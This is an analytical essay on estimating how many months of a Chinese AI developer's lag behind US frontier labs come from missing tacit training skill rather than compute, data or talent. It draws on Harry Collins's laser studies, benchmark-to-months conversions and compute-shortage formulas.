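# How Much of an AI Rival's Lag Comes from Missing Training Skill Rather than Compute, Data or Talent

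## What counts as delay caused by missing training skill

An AI developer's lag is how many months after the leader it reaches a given level of capability. Capability usually means a test score, ideally on a held-out benchmark, whose questions developers could not see or train on. A company can fall behind because it has fewer chips, weaker data or fewer able researchers, because the leader keeps its methods secret, or because its staff have had too little practice training large models.

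A lack of training skill is the hardest of these causes to measure, and it is easy to leave out. In written testimony to the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Kyle Chan put China's best models several months or more behind the American ones and described Chinese labs, especially start-ups, as short of computing power and capital. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, a commentary at aiproem, attributes the same lag to a predictable wait for access and the time each development cycle takes, rather than to weak research. Either explanation could account for a lag of this length, and so could a lack of training skill.

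### The parts of a training effort

In pre-training, the long first stage, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. The developer then makes this base model useful through post-training. Some of this is training on worked examples, and some is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

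Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Experiment compute is the computing power a developer spends on trial runs before the final one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, notes that people in the field often call these "derisking runs". *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. It puts the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed the totals. The rest pays for experiment compute, synthetic data and models that are never released. Denain and Wu reason that a follower who learns from the leader what works should be able to skip many trials. MiniMax's share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies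 are too few to settle it. Many of the choices that skill could improve are made in these trial runs, which outsiders see very little of.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, relative to a fixed baseline. If the leader's methods are three times as efficient as a rival's, the rival needs 3 × 10^25 FLOP to match what the leader gets from 10^25, and the rival's compute factor is 3. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research institute RAND, estimates that methods become about three times as efficient each year and that frontier training compute grows about fivefold, so effective compute at the frontier grows roughly fifteenfold a year.

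Distillation now commonly means training a model on another model's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the original sense is narrower and requires the teacher's full probability distribution over possible outputs, whereas a rival who queries the leader's product may see only the finished text. Distillation complicates any estimate of skill because it gives a rival some of the results of the leader's skill without the skill itself. It probably can't supply all of them, and Epoch AI expects that a rival will still need its own large-scale reinforcement learning to build a model that can reason across a wide range of tasks.

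### Skill, written secrets and talent

Tacit skill is the ability to train models that people gain from experience and that nobody has written down in a form others can use. For example, the loss curve, which plots the model's prediction error during training, may suddenly jump halfway through a run. The error may settle by itself within hours, or the run may be spoiled in a way that only shows weeks later. An engineer who has watched dozens of these curves may judge correctly whether to continue or restart from a saved copy, without being able to state the rule she used.

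A written secret is a method, setting or piece of code that somebody has recorded and others could copy, but that is not public. One example is the data mixture, a file that lists what fraction of the training text comes from web pages, computer code, books and so on.

Talent is the number and general ability of a developer's researchers, not counting what they have learned by training frontier models. Hiring a brilliant mathematics graduate who has never trained a large model increases a company's talent but not yet its tacit skill.

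In a working company, all of this is mixed together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how a developer could protect its "algorithmic insights", the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They find these insights in code, documents, communications and people. A single training recipe can exist at once as code, internal documentation and knowledge in its developers' heads. Insights range in size from a few sentences of ordinary conversation to a pipeline of tens of thousands of lines.

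Their category includes both written secrets and tacit skill. That is reasonable for a study of security, which aims to stop either from leaking, but it is too broad for measuring skill. Knowledge also isn't tacit just because it is in somebody's head. The experts RAND consulted worried most about human channels, including employees who let things slip in casual conversation, and people can only let slip what they can put into words. A setting that an engineer could dictate in ten seconds is effectively a written secret, even if she has never typed it up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a stolen recipe is of little use to a thief without the compute, data and "engineering talent" to execute it. They use "engineering talent" to cover both ability and experience, as people in the field often do.

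### The laser that nobody built from the papers

The classic evidence that written instructions can fall short comes from attempts to copy a laser. In 1970 Harry Collins, a master's student in sociology, was looking for a thesis topic in the laboratories of the University of Essex and chose a group that was trying to replicate a new type of laser, according to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). He followed this with a fuller study, *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974). A TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure earlier ones had managed. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in early 1968 and announced it two years later. By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to.

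Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though there were plenty of papers and several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. Money was hardly the obstacle, since the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000 and a laser laboratory would already own most of it. Someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

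The scientists who taught others to build the laser often did not know which details mattered. One laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which was thought insignificant at the time, and a Canadian scientist recognised its importance only from previous experience. The source laboratory also supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes, giving the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make, but another British group filed theirs roughly to shape, an American group used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated the avoidable loss in this episode at perhaps six months and £2,000.

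The laser study shows that a skill gap can hold up competent people who have the papers and the money, but it gives no reason to expect any particular number of months elsewhere, including in AI. The six months were lost to something anyone could have explained in a sentence, once they knew it needed explaining. Secrecy also caused some of the trouble. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always holds enough to prove you have done the work but never enough to let anyone else repeat it. Collins thought the field unusually suitable for making his point, because it was new and experimental. Computer code also copies exactly, which an electrode does not, so part of what failed to travel between laser laboratories would travel in a code repository.

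Much later Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, defined tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. He sorted what a laboratory visit can transmit into five kinds. Concealed knowledge, meaning tricks that people withhold or that journals have no room for, interested him least, and in the vocabulary used for AI developers it belongs mostly with written secrets. The other kinds survive full openness:

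- details that the expert doesn't think to mention and the learner doesn't know to ask about
- things one can only point at or demonstrate
- habits that work without anyone having noticed that they matter
- abilities, like speaking one's native language, that people exercise without knowing how.

Collins also described how such knowledge becomes routine as scientists understand a procedure better or package it so that a novice can run it. The same should hold for training models. A skill that only two companies have one year may be a documented default the next, so an estimate of how many months a rival loses by lacking it should state the date it applies to.

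### The quantity as a counterfactual

The question, then, is how many months sooner the rival would have reached the leader's level if it had had the leader's tacit skill and everything else had stayed the same. Write T(s, x) for the month in which the rival gets there, where s is tacit skill and x is everything else: chips, data, talent, written secrets, access to other models' outputs. Then

delay due to missing tacit skill = T(s_rival, x_rival) − T(s_leader, x_rival)

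and dividing by the lag gives the share. Anyone can observe the first term once the rival releases its model. The second describes something that never happened. It also needs a starting date, because skill that arrives a week before launch saves almost nothing; the natural choice is the start of the project.

The length of a rival's lag doesn't show how much of it comes from missing training skill, as two invented rivals illustrate. Suppose the leader takes ten months to produce a model, with two months of planning, four of trial runs and four for the final run. Alder and Birch start on the same day as the leader and each take eighteen months, so both are eight months behind. Alder's staff are as experienced as the leader's, but it has half the chips, so its trials and final run each take twice as long. Birch has all the chips it needs, but nobody on its staff has trained a model like this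 before. It runs twice as many trials before it finds settings that work, and it has to repeat the final run because nobody recognises a problem with the first attempt until the end. With the leader's tacit skill, Birch would finish eight months sooner, but Alder would still take eighteen months.

| Developer | Planning | Trial runs | Final run, with restarts | Total | Lag | Saved by the leader's tacit skill | Saved by the leader's chips |
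|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | – | – | – |
| Alder (half the chips) | 2 | 8 | 8 | 18 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Birch (no experience) | 2 | 8 | 8 | 18 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Cedar (both handicaps) | 2 | 16 | 16 | 34 | 24 | 16 | 16 |

*All figures in months; the developers are invented.*

Alder and Birch would publish the same figure for the compute used in the run that produced the model, and Birch's wasted run would not be counted. Real disclosures have the same gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the $5.6 million the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported for its V3 model covered the final run and left out earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

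The shares of a lag attributed to different causes need not add up to 100%. Cedar lags by twenty-four months, and it would save sixteen months if it had the leader's skill or sixteen if it had the leader's chips. These savings total thirty-two months because the two handicaps multiply. Inexperience doubles the number of runs and the chip shortage doubles the time each run takes, so removing either handicap also reduces the delay caused by the other. The claims that two-thirds of a rival's lag comes from missing skill and that two-thirds comes from missing chips can therefore both be true.

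### Why the leftover is not the skill

Since nobody can observe the counterfactual, the obvious approach is to subtract. Start from the lag, take away the months that compute and data explain, and add back the months that distillation saved the rival, since those hide part of the delay. What is left is the know-how remainder:

know-how remainder = lag − months due to compute − months due to data + months saved by distillation

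If a rival lags by eight months, with five due to compute, one due to data and two saved by distillation, the remainder is four. Those four months include the effects of written secrets and talent as well as tacit skill. If a copy of the leader's data mixture would have saved the rival three of them, at most one is left for tacit skill to explain. The remainder also includes any error in the other terms, so if the true figure for compute is anywhere between three and seven months, the remainder is anywhere between two and six. It also includes any cause the analyst forgot, such as a wait for access or a decision to hold back a finished model. Where handicaps multiply, the remainder also depends on which figure one subtracts. Cedar's chip shortage would delay a skilled developer by eight months but delays Cedar by sixteen, so the remainder of its 24-month lag is sixteen months if one subtracts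 the first figure and eight if one subtracts the second.

The sapphire case in Collins's later paper shows that missing skill may explain only part of a delay. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals had an extremely high quality factor, a measure of how long an object keeps ringing after it is struck. No Western laboratory could match the readings until 1999. Western physicists could not rule out that the Russians had special crystals, perhaps from military work, and Collins attributes only some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. At one point, a group in Glasgow spent three weeks trying twenty different suspension arrangements on a crystal that a Moscow physicist had left with them, without success. When they wrote to him, he checked the notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said, so poor material explained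 at least part of their failure.

A better test came in June 1999, when the Moscow physicist returned to Glasgow and worked with the group for a week. They got the high reading from a new Russian crystal and then a similar one from an American-grown crystal, so the high reading could not have depended on a special crystal. AI developers do not lend engineers to rivals for such tests, and an engineer who changes employer brings talent and secrets as well as skill. Separating skill from equipment therefore requires natural experiments, which are events outside the developers' control that change one input for some of them but not others.

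## Measuring how far behind the rival is

The subtraction starts from the rival's lag in months, which evaluators can't observe directly. They estimate it by converting a difference in test scores into months, and the estimate depends a good deal on how they measure and convert the scores.

Single tests are noisy and soon become too easy, so most estimates combine many of them. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that each AI model has one underlying level of capability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability needed to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI then finds the values that best predict all the recorded scores. The units are arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best available score has risen in a straight line,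 by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### Turning scores into months

For example, Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.33 on Epoch AI's index.

One way to measure the lag is to find an earlier leading model with the same score and count the months between the two releases. An exact match is rare. K3's score falls between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex (156.22, released on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.55, released on 5 March). K3 came out 5.3 months after the first and 4.4 months after the second, so its lag is somewhere between those two figures.

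Another approach is to divide the gap in points by the speed at which the frontier moves:

lag in months = 12 × (leader's score − rival's score) ÷ leader's points per year

When K3 came out, the best US model on the index was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.48. K3 scored 5.15 points lower, which is a lag of 4.4 months at 14 points a year. But the best available score stays flat between releases while the fitted trend keeps rising. The trend had reached 163.39 by 16 July, and measuring from it gives a lag of 5.2 months. Measuring from the latest model therefore tends to understate the lag when the leader is due for a release.

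Another method is to fit a line to each side's best models and measure the time between the lines. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) prefers this method because it treats both sides alike, and estimates a lag of 6.1 months. Both lines run through new releases, so the bias from gaps between releases largely cancels. But a line smooths over the rival's latest jump, which scaling01 concedes could disadvantage K3.

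| Method | What K3 is compared with | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the last leader it beat | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.3 |
| Match to the first leader it did not beat | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |
| Gap in points ÷ 14 a year | Claude Fable 5 | 4.4 |
| Gap in points ÷ 14 a year | US trend on 16 July | 5.2 |
| Distance between two trend lines | US and Chinese trends | 6.1 |

*The first four rows are arithmetic on Epoch AI's scores. The last is scaling01's estimate, which used a preliminary K3 score of 155.53.*

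For one model on one index, changing the method changes the estimated lag by almost two months. K3's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7. That range equals about four months of frontier progress, although some of the error also affects the comparison models and cancels out when they are compared.

The date of the estimate matters even more. On 15 July the best Chinese model on the index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at 153.55. The US leader had passed that score on 11 December 2025, so the lag was 7.1 months. The next day, by the same method, it was 4.4 months, because a measured lag grows by a day every day until the rival releases a better model, and then it drops. Anyone who estimates the lag in the week of an impressive release therefore measures it at its lowest.

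Matching finds the date when the leader was at the rival's current level, so a new model from the leader doesn't change it. scaling01 also estimates a forward-looking gap, the time the rival will need to reach the leader's present level. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 puts its score at about 161. The fitted Chinese trend reaches that score in March 2027, eleven months after the announcement, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen months. Because that figure is partly a forecast, it is a poor starting point for a subtraction, but it does show that a rival with a backward-looking lag of five months may need more than five months to catch up.

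### Epoch AI's seven months and four months

For every day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model's score and measured how long it had been since the best US score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. Averaging over every day avoids picking a flattering date. The longest lag involved GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

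Epoch AI later estimated that the best open-weight model was four months behind on average between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone can download. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading US ones are closed.

The two estimates of the Chinese lag, seven months and then four, don't show that it shrank. Over the same five months of 2026, the average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The frontier would take 6.9 months to climb 8 points at a rate of 14 points a year, or 6.4 months at 15 points a year.

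Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI redraws its benchmark scores at random many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these redraws, so a model that is probably worse than the leader can still count. If Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central score to be strictly higher, the average lag would be six months. The rest probably comes from counting from the day a better leader appeared, which gave the shorter of the two matches for K3.

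Under the 5% rule, noisier scores make the lag look shorter, even if no model has changed. Six months is the better starting figure for subtracting the share of the lag due to compute, data and talent. Epoch AI's comparison over time also suggests the lag isn't shrinking, since its earlier estimate for open-weight models was three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

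The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). On CAISI's tests, the model performed like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, it was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old.

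CAISI used a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. Model *i* has a capability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. In this one-parameter version, tasks differ only in difficulty. CAISI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, on a scale where 200 extra points of capability triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each with a margin of error just under 30. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

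CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five domains. The two held-out benchmarks were PortBench, which CAISI built, and a semi-private set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation.

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (held out) | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
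| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, but every score on them is above 90%, which leaves little room for a gap. It trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 percentage points on the two held-out tests and the cyber test.

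Outsiders can't inspect CAISI's private questions, and as a US government body it may have an interest in tests that make US models look good. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. It also says it committed to its suite of tests in advance, which would rule out choosing benchmarks by their results, but a suite fixed in advance can still be unrepresentative. CAISI gives each domain equal weight, and abstract reasoning and cyber contain only one test each. The three tests on which DeepSeek's model did worst therefore carry half the total weight. Giving most of the weight to mathematics and science would produce a shorter lag from the same results.

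Epoch AI's index, which uses a different mix of benchmarks, offers a partial check on the eight-month estimate. It gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 149.24, just below GPT-5. By that score, the model is 6.5 months behind if a one-point difference counts as a tie and 8.5 months behind if it doesn't, so the estimate does not depend on CAISI's private tests alone. But Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released four days before DeepSeek's model, scores 151.00 on the same index and was only about five months behind. A country's lag is its leading developer's lag at the time, but an estimate of training skill should use the lag of the particular developer.

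### How the choice of tests changes the answer

If a developer trains a model on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, the model's score on it will rise faster than its general ability. This isn't necessarily cheating, since customers also look at public benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers tune more aggressively to the public ones. Distillation may also raise public scores.

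Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came before DeepSeek V4 Pro, also trailed by much more on some tests than on others. In CAISI's (2025) evaluation, it scored 89.3 on MMLU-Pro, a public test of knowledge, against 89.8 for GPT-5. On Cybench, where models carry out hacking tasks, it scored 40.0 against GPT-5's 73.5.

Estimates of how far Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 lagged varied widely. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the leading US models on front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that the gap had shrunk to a couple of weeks. scaling01's matching method put the lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems,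 and at 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi thought the model was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and that its benchmark scores probably overstated its ability.

Percentages are even easier to misread. In October 2026, the Straits Times article *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed by just 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. The figure comes from LiveBench, a public benchmark, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Converting that 2.3-point gap into months requires knowing how long the leader took to gain its last 2.3 points, which may be a long time near the top of a test.

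Cyber tests are a narrower measure, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used to track models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so one evaluator's own tests provide evidence that it has narrowed. For general capabilities, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, relied on external data and estimated a lag of four to eight months.

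K3 did less well on cyber tasks than its coding results might suggest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a web browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best US models did so on an average of 20 tasks. UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months.

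The newest figures come second-hand from a late November 2026 Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. It cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and an Epoch AI estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The nine-month lag in its headline is a projection of what might happen if limits on chips and distillation hold Chinese developers back further.

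### Why release dates mislead

All these estimates run from one release to another, but a developer has a capability before it sells it. The lag between finished models is

lag between releases + leader's wait before release − rival's wait before release

The correction can be large. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, write that OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. If a rival had released its model one month after pre-training, a release lag of eight months would have meant a lag of fourteen months in finishing pre-training. OpenAI needed some of those seven months for post-training and testing. Buck and Anders also trace the method behind o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, to a project known as Q*, which existed by November 2023. OpenAI kept the method secret for ten months before releasing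 the first version of o1 in September 2024.

These waits seem to have become shorter. Buck and Anders think that competition now pushes companies to release models fairly soon after they finish training and evaluating them. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model, though scaling01 warns that it may not have been the version announced. scaling01 also suggests that more thorough safety testing by US developers could add about a month to the measured lag. Some finished models are never released, so they are missing from the index. Because the rival's own wait is usually unknown, a correction of one or two months for 2026 is a guess, though a correction of seven months would be hard to defend.

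A leading Chinese developer in 2026 was probably four to eight months behind by release date, and perhaps as much as ten if US developers were holding back finished models. Claims that the lag was only a few weeks rest on too narrow a set of public tests to lower that range. If chips and data accounted for five months of the lag and distillation had not shortened it, the part left to attribute to missing training skill could be anything from less than zero to five months.

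## Converting a compute shortage into months

A compute shortage is the easiest cause of the lag to quantify, so we subtract its effect first. In a hypothetical case, the leader trains with R times as much compute as a rival that matches it in everything else. Both use equally efficient methods at every date, and effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of g each year.

After t years the leader's effective compute is g^t times its starting value, and the rival's is g^t ÷ R times that value. The rival reaches the leader's starting level when g^t = R. Taking logarithms gives t = ln(R) ÷ ln(g) years, so

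delay in months = 12 × ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

The growth factor g is the yearly growth in training compute multiplied by the yearly gain in the efficiency of methods, or 15 on RAND's figures. A tenfold shortage (R = 10) then causes a delay of 12 × 2.30 ÷ 2.71, or about 10 months. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of R, an error in R has a limited effect on the estimate. At this growth rate, doubling R from 10 to 20 adds only three months.

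A compute factor converts in the same way. If a rival has R times less compute than the leader and also needs F times as much for the same result, its total disadvantage is R × F, and the months due to each add up. They did not add up for Cedar, the invented developer short of both chips and experience, because Cedar insisted on a full-size run and took longer over it. The formula applies to a rival that trains a smaller model on the leader's schedule. With half the leader's chips, such a rival would be three months behind, whereas Alder, which also stretched out its runs, was eight months behind. Real developers probably both shrink their models and lengthen their runs.

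The formula also treats R as constant. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap between US and Chinese developers has not changed much, and that this is why the gap in capabilities hasn't either. A constant R would produce a constant lag. But Epoch AI also expects that the current boom in US data centres could widen the gap.

### How fast methods improve

The delay depends heavily on the yearly gain in efficiency, which researchers know only roughly.

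*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives an older estimate of about 3x a year. Using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, it found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly five to fourteen months. The study covers only pre-training and ends before reasoning models. It also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, as one of its co-authors concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. This is a serious flaw here because an estimate of training skill has to measure differences between developers.

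Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the rate at about 6x. They modelled capability as

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from families of Meta's Llama models, whose members share a training recipe but differ in compute. With k fixed, they could work out b for the leading models and see how fast it rose. It rose by 0.297 a year, k averaged 0.168, and exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6. But k rests on three families of four models each. The Llama 2 family alone gives a gain of 4x a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. The full range runs from 1x to 50x, which would make the delay from a tenfold shortage anything from 17 months to 5.

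The highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each of a series of capability levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, MIRI drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line and by a factor of about 60 on a weighted average.

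| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the rate covers | Growth in effective compute (g) | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5× | 17 |
| 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 15× | 10 |
| 6× | Mostly pre-training, without distilled models | 30× | 8 |
| 16× | Catch-up, median | 80× | 6 |
| 60× | Catch-up, weighted average | 300× | 5 |

*Delays for a tenfold compute shortage, if frontier training compute grows fivefold a year.*

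If a rival lags by eight months, a tenfold compute shortage can therefore explain more than the whole lag at 3x, all of it at 6x, or somewhat over half at 60x. Where compute explains more than the whole lag, the rival must have made up time another way, such as through distillation, better methods or tuning its model to the tests.

Other published guesses fall inside the same range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as guessing about 4x a year in 2025, which gives nine months. The Epoch AI essay offers a guess of 10x once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. That gives seven months, with a range of five to twelve.

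The growth of compute is also uncertain. The fivefold figure is RAND's estimate for the frontier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses 4.1x for notable models in general, which raises the delay at the 6x rate from eight months to nearly nine. If training compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at 6x, a tenfold shortage would mean a 15-month delay. This scenario may be plausible, since Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute.

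### Why catch-up is faster than progress at the frontier

In the formula, g should be the rate of frontier progress, meaning how quickly better methods improve the best models, and MIRI's rates don't quite measure that. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* distinguishes frontier progress from catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that somebody has already reached. Catch-up can be faster because the first model to reach a level can generate training data for later ones, and because other developers learn from its release that the level is within reach.

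Ho, Denain and colleagues removed distilled models from their sample, although public information often doesn't reveal which models are distilled. MIRI deliberately kept them, reasoning that developers will by default use existing models to train new ones. Distillation has therefore already shortened the five or six months calculated from MIRI's rates. The formula for the know-how remainder adds back the months that distillation saved, so using it with MIRI's figure counts some of those months twice, though nobody has measured how many.

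There are other reasons to think the catch-up rates are too high for this purpose:

- Picking the model with the least compute at each level favours models whose compute somebody has underestimated.
- Developers have learned to tune their models to the benchmarks.
- MIRI scored reasoning models at their highest effort without counting the compute they used while answering.

A commenter on the post objected that the result was due to Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, which both used a lot of compute for their ability. Rerunning the analysis without them lowered the weighted average from 57x to 44x and left the median at 16x, and the commenter withdrew the claim. But the rates for individual levels ranged from about 2x to 30,000x a year, which is hard to reconcile with a steady trend.

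Catch-up can be very fast, though. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall by a factor of about 40 a year.

The safer figure for the subtraction is 6x, with distillation handled separately. This figure still includes improvements in data, which Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) make up most of what people call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han's experiments for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) suggest the same for pre-training between 2019 and 2024. Using 6x therefore assumes that the rival's data improve as fast as the leader's, and any lag caused by a shortfall in data has to be subtracted as well.

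### Which compute to count

R could be the ratio of the final training runs or of the entire research budgets, and the two ratios can differ considerably. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's spending on research compute at $5 billion in 2024. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million over twelve-month periods that ended somewhat later. Multiplying by the share each company spent on final runs gives roughly $480 million for OpenAI, $32 million for MiniMax and $27 million for Z.ai.

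| Rival | What is compared | OpenAI's advantage (R) | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Final runs | 15 | 10 |
| MiniMax | Whole research budget | 35 | 13 |
| Z.ai | Final runs | 18 | 10 |
| Z.ai | Whole research budget | 23 | 11 |

*Arithmetic from Denain and Wu's figures, with effective compute growing 30-fold a year.*

These ratios compare dollars, and a dollar buys fewer useful operations in an experiment that keeps stopping and starting than in a well-managed final training run. Z.ai's figure excludes hardware that it owns. About 40% of the training compute for MiniMax's released models went into video generation, which doesn't improve its language models.

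Counting only final runs gives a low estimate of the delay due to compute, because in practice a rival also needs compute for experiments to find, or at least check, many methods for itself. The argument for counting only final runs is that the formula already gives the rival the leader's methods, so it has nothing left to discover. But if an analyst does this and attributes the rest of the lag to know-how, any delay caused by a shortage of experiment compute is counted as know-how. Counting whole budgets gives a high estimate, because a follower can skip some of the experiments that the leader had to run.

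The tenfold figure in the worked example, if anything, understates the compute shortage at the smaller Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) combined.

### Estimates for individual models

Epoch AI publishes estimates of the compute used in individual models' final training runs. It estimates 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, but labels the figure speculative.

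| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | GPT-5's advantage (R) | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | 4.4 | 5 |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) | September 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | Likely | 15 | 10 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 16 | 10 |

*The last two columns are arithmetic, with effective compute growing 30-fold a year.*

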